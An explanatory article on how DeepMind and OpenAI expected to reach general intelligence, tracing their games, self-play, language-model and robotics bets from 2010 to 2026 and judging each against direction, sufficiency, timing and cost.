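# How AI labs thought they would reach general intelligence, and how well their theories held up

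## What is a lab's theory of the path to AGI, and how can it be judged?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do, unlike a program that can only play chess or read X-rays. Several companies, which the industry calls labs, have made building it their stated goal. DeepMind, the earliest of the large ones, started in London in 2010 and now belongs to Google. OpenAI followed in San Francisco at the end of 2015, and former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. None of them knew how to build AGI when it began, but each had a theory, meaning a belief about which method would lead there, in what stages, how soon and for how much money. Those theories have changed several times since 2010, and the labs and their disputes have produced enough documents for an outsider to check the theories against events.

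### What counts as AGI

The term "AGI" is older than any of these companies, and people have never agreed on its meaning. Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with it independently in 2001, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026).

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI uses "AGI" to mean "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at DeepMind, 2023) instead ranks general systems by how they compare, on most non-physical tasks, with adults who have the relevant skill. A "Competent" AGI matches at least the 50th percentile of those adults, an "Expert" AGI at least the 90th, and an "Exceptional" AGI at least the 99th. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues,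 2026), also from DeepMind, uses "AGI" on its own to mean the Competent level.

A system that beats 60 percent of skilled adults at most desk work is AGI by DeepMind's definition but probably not by OpenAI's, since Morris and colleagues put OpenAI's threshold at the higher Exceptional level. That placement is open to dispute, because if "outperform humans" means outperforming the average worker, the two definitions are nearly the same. They also differ in scope, since economically valuable work, read literally, includes plumbing and nursing, which DeepMind's ladder leaves out. And a test of economic value seems to require that someone deploy the system, whereas DeepMind's researchers want to count what it could do.

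Other choices change the score just as much. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued in 2023 that the chatbots of that year were already AGI because they were so general, while Morris and colleagues put the same chatbots at their lowest level of AGI, "Emerging". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines AGI as matching the mental range of a well-educated adult, and scores OpenAI's GPT-4 at 27 percent and GPT-5 at 57 percent. These percentages depend on how the definition divides up the mind, so they are not simple measures of progress toward AGI.

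By September 2026 people disagreed publicly about whether AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing for a new model, GPT-6 Astra, by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", as Siegler reports in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that Brockman gave no definition or test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Such claims are also hard to judge because a model's score can depend on the software around it. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard software and 99.9 percent with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. Genewein and colleagues, in a version of their paper that cites results from November 2026, describe current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough.

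It is therefore much better to check a theory against the specific abilities, dates and sums of money the lab named in advance than to ask whether the lab reached AGI.

### How the systems learn

Nearly everything the labs have tried relies on neural networks, programs made of layers of simple units that pass numbers to one another. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight, and the weights determine what the network does. A training algorithm sets the weights by repeatedly running examples through the network, measuring its errors and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce those errors. In this way, the network learns patterns that its makers never specified. Researchers call this deep learning because the networks have many layers.

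Compute is the amount of calculation that training or running a model takes, and loosely also the chips that do it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly trends to estimate how fast the supply grows: a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much calculation, spending on chips rises about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the calculation needed for a given result about threefold. The product is 11.25, which they round down to ten. At that rate, supply grows ten-thousandfold in four years, so a method that failed for lack of compute may be worth trying again within a few years.

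Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of writing. Agüera y Arcas argues, in an interview with Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that doing this well takes grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world. As a model's size, data and compute grow, its errors fall in a regular pattern, and a scaling law is a measurement of that pattern. The scaling hypothesis is the much broader claim that more compute and data, applied to simple general methods, is the main thing AGI needs. Someone can accept every measured scaling law and still reject the hypothesis, because a model may get steadily better at predicting text without gaining some ability that AGI requires.

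Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and error. The system acts, receives a reward or a penalty, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to reward. In self-play, a form of RL, the system competes against a copy of itself, so its opponent improves as fast as it does. RL can start from a blank network or follow pre-training. After pre-training, it can turn a language model into a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. The reward in that case often comes from something a computer can check, such as the answer to a sum or whether a program runs.

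A multimodal model handles several kinds of data, such as text, images, sound and video. A world model predicts how its surroundings will change, including in response to actions. An agent takes a series of actions towards a goal, often with software tools such as a web browser. Its time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do the tasks that the agent completes in half of its attempts. Automated AI research is AI doing the work of building better AI, and researchers call it recursive self-improvement if the whole loop runs without people.

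### The parts of a bet

A bet is a lab's belief that a particular method is a main route to AGI, backed by staff and compute. The backing distinguishes a bet from the many different beliefs that individual employees hold at any large lab. A roadmap is the lab's stated sequence of steps, with or without dates. A complete bet includes a method, an order of steps, a date and a cost.

Labs seldom state all four. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's leading researcher, did so in an email of 12 July 2017, which OpenAI (2024) later published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. His method was very large experiments in simulated worlds where many agents compete. The steps were faster chips, then enormous overnight experiments, then the discovery of the right algorithm. Sutskever thought the experiments might be big enough in as little as four years, with two to four more years to find the algorithm,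 which gives a date of roughly 2023 to 2025. He put the price at less than $10 billion in hardware.

The Charter, published the following year, gives no cost estimate and calls the timeline uncertain. Because it predicts no date, it can't be shown wrong about timing, but it also reveals much less about what OpenAI expected.

### Four tests

A lab's theory can be judged on direction (whether its method mattered), sufficiency (whether the method was enough by itself), timing (whether it delivered when promised) and cost (whether it delivered at the expected price).

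Suppose a fictional lab called Larkfield announces in 2014 that robots will learn to cook by practising in simulated kitchens, and that by 2018, for $100 million, one of them will make dinner in any home. Larkfield misses that deadline, but one of its robots succeeds in 2026, after the project has cost $3 billion. The robot has practised for millions of hours in simulated kitchens, and it burns the food when engineers leave that stage out. It also needs a language model to follow a recipe.

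Larkfield was right about the direction, since the robot is worse without the simulated practice. It was wrong that simulation would be sufficient, because simulation alone never produced a robot that could cook. The work took twelve years instead of the promised four, and the cost estimate was off by a factor of thirty. Someone could therefore cite facts to argue either that Larkfield was right all along or that it was wrong about everything.

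Direction is the easiest of the four tests to pass, perhaps too easy, because almost any method ends up somewhere inside a large system. A method should count only if the system is worse without it. Outsiders rarely get to compare the system with and without the method, so they have to rely on weaker signs, such as whether the systems that eventually worked still used it and how much compute their makers devoted to it.

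A missed date is only weak evidence that a lab chose the wrong method. But if a different method produces the promised ability and the lab's method adds nothing to it, the lab was wrong about the method, not just the date. Judging a cost figure also requires checking what it covered, since Sutskever's $10 billion was for hardware alone.

### What the evidence can prove

Dated public plans are the best evidence of what a lab predicted, because their wording and date are fixed and anyone can look them up. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that agents might "join the workforce" that year, as Wiggers (2025) reported in *OpenAI is turning its attention to ‘superintelligence’*. Such a statement can be checked a year later, but it cannot show that the lab believed it, because public plans also attract money and recruits. In March 2019, Brockman and Sutskever wrote in *The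 OpenAI Mission* that it was "hard to know how far away" AGI was. Their post accompanied a new company structure designed to raise more capital, and in it they also wrote that OpenAI was hiring.

Private emails released in court often include what public plans leave out, especially prices and doubts, but the released emails are only a selection. OpenAI published Sutskever's email in a post arguing its side against Elon Musk, the co-founder who was suing it, and redacted whole passages of the correspondence. Musk's case has since made far more public. The court had reportedly unsealed thousands of pages by early 2026, and the trial began in Oakland that April, as Roytburg described for Fortune in *Musk vs. Altman* (2026). The *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* combines the court's releases with OpenAI's own posts, so it helps to check which of the two a message came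 from. Emails also don't necessarily show what their writers believed. In the summer of 2017, Sutskever was writing regular updates to Musk, whose money OpenAI needed, so he had reason to sound optimistic.

Press reports from inside a lab rank lower. They can show that an idea was in circulation, as *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* (Goldman, 2024) does for OpenAI's five-level scale, but they are unreliable on exact terms. For example, reports differ on how OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its main investor, defines AGI. Wiggers describes the definition as systems that can generate at least $100 billion in profits. The Decoder, citing a story from The Information, says the systems must outperform humans at most commercially valuable work and also earn early investors about $100 billion.

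Later recollections rank last as evidence of what a lab expected, even when the speaker was in the room. In OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), Altman picks out three results from 2017: a bot for the video game Dota, a language model that had learned to detect sentiment, and a method for learning from human preferences. Sutskever's June 2017 update to Musk also has a heading for robotics, with a promise of a dexterous robot hand within six months. Altman leaves out the robots, and he concedes "many losses" without naming any. Google DeepMind also presents its history as a run of successes. Such recollections are good evidence of what a lab now values, and they can explain a decision when no document records the reasons, but they cannot show what the lab expected before it knew the outcome. Sworn testimony about events eight years earlier has the same flaw, though the witness has more reason to be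 careful.

### The main bets, 2010 to 2026

The years mark when each bet was new or at its height. They overlap because labs seldom dropped one bet entirely when they took up another.

| Years | Bet |
|---|---|
| 2010–2019 | DeepMind: RL with neural networks, with games from Atari to Go to StarCraft II as the proving ground |
| 2016–2019 | OpenAI: self-play, simulated worlds and robot hands |
| 2018–2023 | OpenAI, then most of the industry: ever larger language models, on the transformer design that Google researchers invented in 2017 |
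| 2023–2024 | Google and OpenAI: multimodal models that take in text, images and sound, and then models that generate video |
| 2024–2025 | OpenAI, then its rivals: reasoning models, which bring RL back on top of pre-training |
| 2025 | OpenAI, Anthropic and others: agents that do paid work |
| 2025 | Google DeepMind: world models such as Genie 3, which generates interactive environments |
| 2026 | The leading labs: automated AI research |

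## Did learning to play games lead DeepMind towards general intelligence?

### The founding theory

DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, planned to reach AGI by combining machine learning with systems neuroscience, which studies what the brain's circuits compute. In *From academia to industry* (2014), Legg described the goal as creating "artificial agents with general intelligence". Hassabis had taken a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience with AGI in mind. In an interview for the Kurzweil Library's *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* (2010), he said he wanted to find the algorithms the brain uses, which engineers could then implement quite differently in silicon. He thought copying the brain's wiring was at least fifty years away from producing AGI.

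Games appear in that article only as the narrow AI that Hassabis, a former video game designer, had left behind. But when Legg was asked in a 2011 interview for a milestone that would put human-level AI within about five years, he named a machine that could learn a very wide range of games from raw perception and "transfer understanding across games". In O'Reilly's *Architects of Intelligence*, a book of interviews, Hassabis later called games "just our training domain" for general algorithms. He explained in a conversation at Stanford, which McDowell (2026) published, that games are self-contained, that people designed them to be challenging, that they have a clear score, and that a program can practise them many times without hurting anyone.

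DeepMind's theory was that a learning algorithm general enough to master many games, developed with help from neuroscience, would also work outside games. Legg's remark about transfer is a useful standard for judging this theory, because a lab could master one game after another and still not meet that standard.

### How the Atari system learned

DeepMind's first big result was DQN (deep Q-network), which learned to play video games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s console. Before it succeeded, the program went months without winning a single point at Pong, the simplest of the games, and Hassabis wondered whether the company was ten or twenty years too early.

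DQN received the pixels on the screen, the score and a list of the available actions. Its neural network took in recent frames and calculated a number for each action, called a Q-value. The Q-value was an estimate of the total reward the agent would collect if it took that action and then played as well as it could, with later rewards counting for less. DQN usually took the action with the highest Q-value, but occasionally took a random one so that it could discover better actions.

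Nobody could tell the network the correct Q-values, so it had to learn from its own later estimates. An action's value should equal the reward it brings at once plus the discounted value of the best action available next. Whenever the two sides disagree, the algorithm moves the estimate part of the way towards agreement:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here, s is the current situation, a is the action, r is the reward, s′ is the next situation, and a′ is any action available there. The discount γ (gamma) shrinks future rewards, and the learning rate α (alpha) sets the size of the correction.

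In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Suppose the network's estimate for moving left is 2.0. The program moves left, the ball breaks a brick worth 1 point, and the highest Q-value in the new situation is 3.0. With γ at 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 3.0 = 3.97, so the old estimate was 1.97 too low. With α at 0.1, the new estimate is 2.0 + 0.1 × 1.97 = 2.197. Since the situation before the move now looks better, the estimate for the action that led to it will also rise the next time the program updates it. Over many updates, credit for the brick spreads back to the earlier moves that led to breaking it.

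A program could store the Q-values for a small game in a table, but Atari games produce far too many different screens for that. DQN instead adjusts its network's weights to move the output towards the target, which also changes the estimates for similar screens. This lets it handle screens it has never seen, but it also makes training unstable. Successive frames are almost identical, and a network that learns from them in order tends to overfit to the last few seconds of play. DeepMind addressed this with experience replay, in which the program stores its experiences and trains on random samples of them. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) reported in *From Pixels to Actions* that performance deteriorated severely when the team switched replay off.

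DQN beat earlier machine learning methods on 43 of 49 games. On more than half of them it scored above 75 percent on a scale where random play is 0 and a professional games tester is 100. In Breakout it learned to dig a tunnel through one end of the wall so that the ball bounced around behind it. The algorithm was general, in that DeepMind used the same network design and settings for every game. But DeepMind trained a new network for each game, so each trained player was a specialist.

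### Taking away the human games and the rules

Go was the next target because it has about 10^170 possible positions, far too many to search by brute force. AlphaGo combined a network that proposed moves, a network that estimated who was winning, and a search that used both to look ahead. The move network first learned to imitate human players from 100,000 games by strong amateurs (Quanta Magazine, 2017), then improved by playing against itself. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one.

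AlphaGo Zero learned without human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe the training loop in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. A single network takes the board position as input and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the winner. A search then runs 1,600 simulated continuations from that position and produces better move probabilities than the network's. The program plays itself to the end of the game, using this search to choose each move. Training then moves the network's move probabilities closer to the search's, and its estimate of the winner closer to the actual result. The improved network makes the next searches stronger.

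After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play that many. The team also trained an identical network to imitate expert moves. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero could beat it after less than a day of training. In Go at least, learning from human examples limited how well the network could eventually play.

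Much of the program's strength came from search. In a larger version, the network alone had an Elo rating of 3,055, and the network with search had 5,185. A player rated 200 points higher wins about three games in four. This kind of search requires knowing exactly what each move leads to. The rules of Go provide that information, but most real-life situations have no such rules.

At the end of 2017, AlphaZero dropped the tricks specific to Go, such as exploiting the symmetry of the board. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) applied one algorithm to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. In 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none, while examining about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. It needed the rules of each game, 5,000 of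 Google's specialised chips to generate practice games, and a separate network for each game. A trained shogi network cannot play Go well, according to the book *Learning to Play* (2026).

MuZero planned without being given a game's rules. AlphaZero looked ahead with a perfect simulator, but MuZero learned its own model of the game. Instead of reconstructing the board or the screen, the model predicted only what planning requires: the next move to play, the eventual outcome and the immediate reward. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) reported that MuZero matched AlphaZero at all three board games and set a new record average on 57 Atari games. This was probably the biggest step towards the founders' goal, since robots and assistants also have to act without being given the rules. But MuZero still had to practise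 in the real game, for 20 billion frames on each Atari title. Its model also did not account for chance, and the team did not tackle games with hidden information, such as poker.

### StarCraft and the last Atari games

For StarCraft II, a real-time war game with hidden information and an enormous choice of actions, DeepMind went back to training on human games. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will at first do worse when it builds aircraft, and random exploration will almost never find the thousands of steps needed to use aircraft well. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues therefore first trained AlphaStar to imitate human replays, then penalised it during RL for straying too far from what it had copied. Imitation alone put it above 84 percent of ranked players.

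Plain self-play also fails in StarCraft because strategies can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. A program that trains only against its latest self can go round that cycle forever. DeepMind instead trained a league of twelve agents, some of them only to find weaknesses in the others. Each agent trained for 44 days on 32 chips. AlphaStar finished above 99.8 percent of ranked players, under speed limits that DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes as professionally approved. It played anonymously, so the games did not test whether a person could learn to exploit it by playing it repeatedly.

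Atari had not been solved either. DQN's successors had enormous average scores but still failed at some games. MuZero beat the human benchmark on 51 of the 57 games and often learned next to nothing on the rest. In Montezuma's Revenge a player may need hundreds of actions before the first reward, and in Skiing the penalty for a missed gate comes only at the end of the run. The discount in the Q-value formula makes such delayed rewards and penalties even harder to learn from. With γ at 0.99, a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1 percent of its value, whereas with γ at 0.9999 it counts for 95 percent.

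Agent57 solved both problems by learning 32 ways to play, with different discounts on future reward and different amounts of extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, while a controller chose the ones that suited each game. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) reported the first agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games. It needed 78 billion frames, which at 60 frames a second is about 41 years of continuous play. Two years later, *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) reported reaching the same benchmark in 390 million frames. That is still about 75 days of play, whereas the human tester behind the original benchmark practised each game for around two hours.

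### The strongest statement of the theory

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, set out the boldest version of the theory with Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton in *Reward is enough* (2021). They hypothesised that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward by an agent acting in its environment. A squirrel that needs food has to see nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead thieves, so pursuing one simple goal in a rich enough environment requires perception, memory and social skill. Their main example is AlphaZero, which learned openings, tactics and endgames from only wins and losses. They inferred that a powerful RL agent in a rich environment could develop general intelligence without researchers designing a separate goal for each ability.

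Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), objecting to combining everything an agent should care about into a single number. An agent that tracks several goals separately can adjust when their importance changes, which the researchers think makes it safer.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), David Abel and colleagues, including Singh and Precup themselves, proved a more formal limit. Some tasks cannot be expressed by any reward that depends only on the current situation and action. For example, a robot might have to patrol a building always clockwise or always anticlockwise, never mixing the two. If both consistent routes earn the maximum reward, then both directions are equally good at every corner, so a robot that mixes them also earns the maximum. Adding a memory of the robot's direction to its situation solves this example, so the proof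 narrows the hypothesis without refuting it.

The bigger difficulty is that the hypothesis does not specify which environment is rich enough or how much experience the agent will need. Silver and his co-authors offered no guarantee about the amount of experience. If an agent fails to become intelligent, its makers can always say that its environment was not rich enough. The claim may well be true in principle, since evolution produced people by something like trial and error. But it would still be a poor plan for a company if 41 years of play per Atari game is typical of the experience an agent needs.

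### Did the skills transfer?

In *Schema Networks* (2017), Ken Kansky and colleagues at the AI company Vicarious tested whether an agent's skill at a game carried over to altered versions of it. They trained an agent on Breakout with A3C, a DeepMind algorithm, until it played well. Then they changed the game in ways that would barely trouble a person, such as moving the paddle up slightly or putting an unbreakable wall in the middle. The agent's scores fell sharply. It had learned which movements earned points on the screens it had trained on, but apparently no general rule such as "keep the paddle under the ball". Vicarious was promoting a rival method, which kept far more of its score but received a list of objects, while A3C received raw pixels. This difference in input explains only part of the gap, because an A3C agent that also received information about the objects did badly too.

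Programs that learn board games have a similar weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang and colleagues trained an opponent against KataGo, a strong open-source program that learns in much the same way as AlphaZero. The opponent played Go badly by ordinary standards, but it won more than 97 percent of its games by luring KataGo into blunders. Human experts could learn the trick and use it without a computer. So a program can be far better than any champion at normal Go and still not understand the game well enough to handle strange positions.

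DeepMind responded by training agents on far more varied games. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), its Open-Ended Learning Team described agents trained in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world in which software generates the landscape, the objects, the other players and the goals. An agent sees the world in the first person and receives its goal as a short description, such as being near a purple cube. Throughout training, the software chose tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent at that stage. Each agent in the final generation played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds, over 200 billion training steps.

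The team tested the agents on games kept out of training, including hide and seek and capture the flag. The agents scored at least some reward on every test task that a person could solve. They learned some difficult new tasks with 30 minutes of further training, while agents trained from scratch never learned them. This is the sort of transfer Legg had asked for. But scoring some reward is a low standard, and the agents often met it by trying things until something worked. All the games also shared the same physics, controls and small set of shapes, so the experiment could not show whether the agents would cope with anything outside XLand.

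### What neuroscience contributed, and what came out of the games

DeepMind advertised experience replay more than any other contribution from neuroscience. Kumaran and Hassabis likened it to the way the hippocampus, a brain structure, rapidly replays recent experiences during rest and sleep. The likeness is real, but Long-Ji Lin had already used experience replay in RL in 1992, as Kapturowski and colleagues acknowledge, so neuroscience was at best a reason to revive it. The later advances came mostly from outside neuroscience. AlphaZero and MuZero got their strength from tree search, better network designs and a great many chips.

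In 2010, Hassabis also asked the harder question of how to get from raw perception to an abstract idea such as what a city is. He expected brain imaging and recordings from single cells to help. Language models arguably made more progress by training on text, which already expresses abstract ideas.

AlphaFold was DeepMind's greatest success outside games. It predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its chemical sequence, and it won Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Hassabis dates the project to the team's return from Seoul after the Lee match, and he says protein folding resembles Go because in both, a network learns to guide a search through more possibilities than anyone could check. But AlphaFold learned from about 150,000 protein structures that biologists had worked out over fifty years, with no self-play and no reward.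 It is good evidence that DeepMind had learned to pick problems with a clear objective and assemble a team around them, but much weaker evidence about whether playing games leads to general intelligence. Google DeepMind's history of itself includes two achievements that descend far more directly from the games but are much narrower, MuZero's work on compressing YouTube videos and AlphaDev's faster sorting algorithms.

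### The turn to Gemini

In *Reward is enough*, Silver and his co-authors doubted that learning to predict text would be sufficient for broad intelligence, because people use language to get things done in the world. When the paper appeared, OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had been out for a year. DeepMind announced its own large language model, Gopher, in December 2021. Researchers did not abandon the older programme all at once. Gato, a single network that played Atari and captioned images, appeared in 2022, but had learned mostly by imitating other systems. In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, the group that had invented the transformer, and put Hassabis in charge. The merged lab's main product became Gemini, a family of models that start from pre-training.

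In 2026, Hassabis said that the broad plan of 2010 had gone "unbelievably well", with one exception on the scientific side. The effectiveness of transformers on language was "probably the only surprise to me over the last 15 years", because it meant that a system could learn language from the internet without acting in the world, either through robots or in simulations. That is a large exception, since learning by acting was the core of the games programme. He suspects that language models get some of their grounding in reality from the people who rate their answers during RL, which would support part of the old theory. But models learn a great deal about the world in pre-training, before anyone rates their answers.

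He also regrets how the change came about. He would have preferred to build AGI slowly in something like CERN, the European physics laboratory, and release specialised tools such as AlphaFold along the way, even if AGI arrived ten years later. He thinks the games programme is unfinished. He told Fast Company Middle East in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis on the long game of AI* (2026) that AlphaGo's Move 37 against Lee was creative, but that true creativity would mean inventing a game as deep as Go, which current systems are nowhere near doing.

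### The four tests

DeepMind's theory was partly right about the direction. RL became a standard stage in training the leading models, where it builds on pre-training, and DeepMind did more than anyone to show that it could handle large problems. Hassabis remembers it as an academic subject that people used mostly on toy puzzles. The evidence that games mattered is weaker. Nobody has shown that a leading language model would be worse if no one had ever trained an agent on Atari, though engineers who learned their trade that way might disagree. The evidence for the neuroscience half of the theory is weaker still.

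DeepMind's results so far don't support the theory that learning from reward is sufficient for general intelligence. Its most general systems begin by learning from an enormous amount of human writing, although AlphaGo Zero had seemed to make human data unnecessary. Go is unusual because a program can generate all the experience it needs and check every result perfectly. In 2019, AlphaStar already needed replays of human games to find strategies that self-play would have missed. Defenders of *Reward is enough* can still reply that no one has tried a rich enough environment, and nothing so far rules that out.

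The founders' timing is hard to judge because they published no schedule for the steps between Pong and AGI. DeepMind beat outsiders' expectations where they existed, and many people had thought a Go victory was still a decade away. Transfer came more slowly. XLand showed it within one simulated world ten years after Legg's remark.

The founders gave no cost estimate. Hassabis recalls that DeepMind began with a couple of million dollars. In 2019, the year of AlphaStar and MuZero, it lost about £477 million, according to its accounts. Those accounts do not separate games from other research, so the cost of the games programme is unknown.

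## What did OpenAI expect from simulated worlds and robots, and how accurate were its 2017 forecasts?

OpenAI's first research plan looked a lot like DeepMind's, with a household robot and a language agent added. In June 2016, six months after the lab's launch, Sutskever, Brockman, Altman and Musk published four technical goals. They credited DeepMind's game-playing programs as an inspiration and admitted that "our current ideas will not be enough to achieve our long-term goal".

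OpenAI (2016) set four goals. The first was to measure progress by how well an agent achieves what its user intends across a wide range of environments, including games, robotics and language tasks. The second was to get an off-the-shelf robot to do basic housework. The third was to build an agent that could carry out a complex task described in words and ask questions if the description was ambiguous. The fourth was to build a single agent that could solve a wide variety of games. The founders expected progress on any one project to help the others because they thought the same general learning algorithms would drive all of them.

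### Turning the digital world into games

Gym, a toolkit that OpenAI had released that April, gave every task the same form. The environment sent the agent an observation, the agent sent back an action, and the environment returned a new observation and a reward. Researchers could therefore use the same reinforcement learning algorithm on Pong, a board game or a simulated robot without rewriting it.

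OpenAI's *Universe* (December 2016) extended this to any program that a person can operate. The agent received the pixels on a remote computer's screen and controlled a virtual keyboard and mouse, so in principle it could play any computer game, browse the web or edit a spreadsheet without access to the program's code. The first release included the Atari games, a thousand Flash games (small games that ran in web browsers) and 80 miniature browser tasks, such as clicking a particular button or replying to a message in a mock inbox. OpenAI planned to train one agent on all of it until the agent could quickly master programs it had never seen, which would be "a major step towards general intelligence". In *Issue 19* of his newsletter Import AI, Jack Clark (2016) announced the release for OpenAI and concluded that labs would now compete more over environments and compute than over static datasets.

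The early results were modest. An agent learned in an hour to play Pong at a speed too fast for human players, and RL also worked on several racing games. But Universe was much harder than Atari for two reasons. First, RL needs a reward, and only 100 of the thousand Flash games came with one, which OpenAI's software had to read from the score on the screen. Second, on some browser tasks the agent never found the reward, so it had nothing to learn from. A program that clicks at random on an airline's website, for example, will practically never book the right flight. OpenAI got around this on some tasks by first training the agent to imitate people.

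The other problem was speed. Universe ran ordinary software in real time, and OpenAI said RL agents needed tens of millions of trials. At five seconds a trial, ten million trials take 19 months on one copy of a program. OpenAI could run many copies at once, but each needed its own machine time and suffered from network lag. It later retired Universe in favour of Retro, a library of old console games that run in fast emulators. AI that operates a computer through its screen and mouse arrived later, in models that had already learned from text and images.

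### Why self-play looked like a path to AGI

By mid-2017, Sutskever had a more specific idea, that general intelligence might come from self-play. In a 12 June update to Musk, he headed one section "Self play as a key path to AGI" and called self-play in worlds with many agents "magical".

He was impressed by how self-play keeps the difficulty matched to an agent's skill. RL depends on differences between outcomes. A chess beginner playing a world champion loses every game whatever they try, so no move looks better than any other. Against an opponent who moves at random, the beginner soon wins every game, and the results are again uninformative. The variance of a win-or-lose result is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of winning, so it is 0.25 when p is one half and about 0.01 when p is one in a hundred. An agent that plays a copy of itself always has about a one-half chance of winning, however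 good it becomes.

Sutskever compared this to a group of children, who find each other's company challenging at any age, and thought the same would hold for a group of superintelligences. He wrote that self-play gets "something out of nothing", because the rules of a game can be simple while the best strategy is immensely complex, and that the agents could become more intelligent without bound.

This is a good argument that the challenge never runs out, but a much weaker one about what the agents will become good at. OpenAI was training simulated ant-shaped robots to wrestle, and two agents that keep wrestling will get extremely good at wrestling, but not necessarily at anything else. To produce general intelligence, the contest would have to reward everything that general intelligence includes, and nobody had designed such a contest. Language shows the difficulty. In the same email, Sutskever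 reported that OpenAI was trying to get agents to invent a language of their own, and that so far they were "doing 'stuff'". Even if that had worked, the agents' language would not have been English and would not have contained anything people know. The transformer paper, which led to the language models that replaced OpenAI's self-play work, came out on the day he sent the email.

### Dota 2, first with one player and then with five

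OpenAI tested self-play at scale on Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight for about 45 minutes to destroy each other's base. Each player controls a "hero" with its own abilities and can see only part of the map. Zaremba, who led the robotics team, thought Musk had suggested Dota, but Brockman testified in 2026 that it was his own idea. In Brockman's account from the time of the project, the team went down the list of popular games on Twitch, a streaming site, and picked the first that ran on Linux and let programs control the players.

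The team began with simpler one-on-one matches. An engineer spent about three months writing rules for a bot by hand. A colleague then trained a bot with RL and self-play, and it beat the handwritten bot after a week or two of work, team member Szymon Sidor recalled in Y Combinator's *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros* (2017). In early July the bot won its first game against a semi-professional, then lost several more.

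In August the team took the bot to The International, the game's world championship, and tested it on professionals all week. One of them, Pajkatt, lost twice and then won by buying an item early in the game that the bot had never faced in training. The team fixed this by having the training bots sometimes buy it. Two days later, a newer version had learned to lure opponents in by taking damage it could have avoided at the start. This looked like a bug, and the team's test player lost five times in a row by running in for an easy kill. Since a patient player could exploit the habit, the engineers used the older bot for the opening and switched to the newer one afterwards.

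On 11 August 2017 the bot beat the world's best one-on-one players. OpenAI then let the public play it on about 50 computers, and people found many ways to beat it. Sidor had expected this, because a bot trained by self-play only learns about situations that come up in its own games.

The full game was a much bigger project. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) described OpenAI Five, which used five copies of one neural network with about 159 million weights. Each copy made about 20,000 decisions per match, compared with about 150 moves in a game of Go. The system played its latest version in 80 percent of its practice games and older versions in the rest.

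OpenAI Five trained for 180 days between June 2018 and April 2019, using about 770 petaflop/s-days of compute. A machine doing a million billion calculations a second would take more than two years to do that much. Because the game kept changing and the engineers kept changing the network, they developed methods, which they called surgery, for transferring a trained network's skill to a network of a different shape. They used surgery more than twenty times.

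On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. The following week it played 7,257 games against the public and won 99.4 percent. OpenAI counted 3,140 abandoned games as wins, but without them the rate is still about 99.0 percent. Twenty-nine of the 3,193 teams won at least once.

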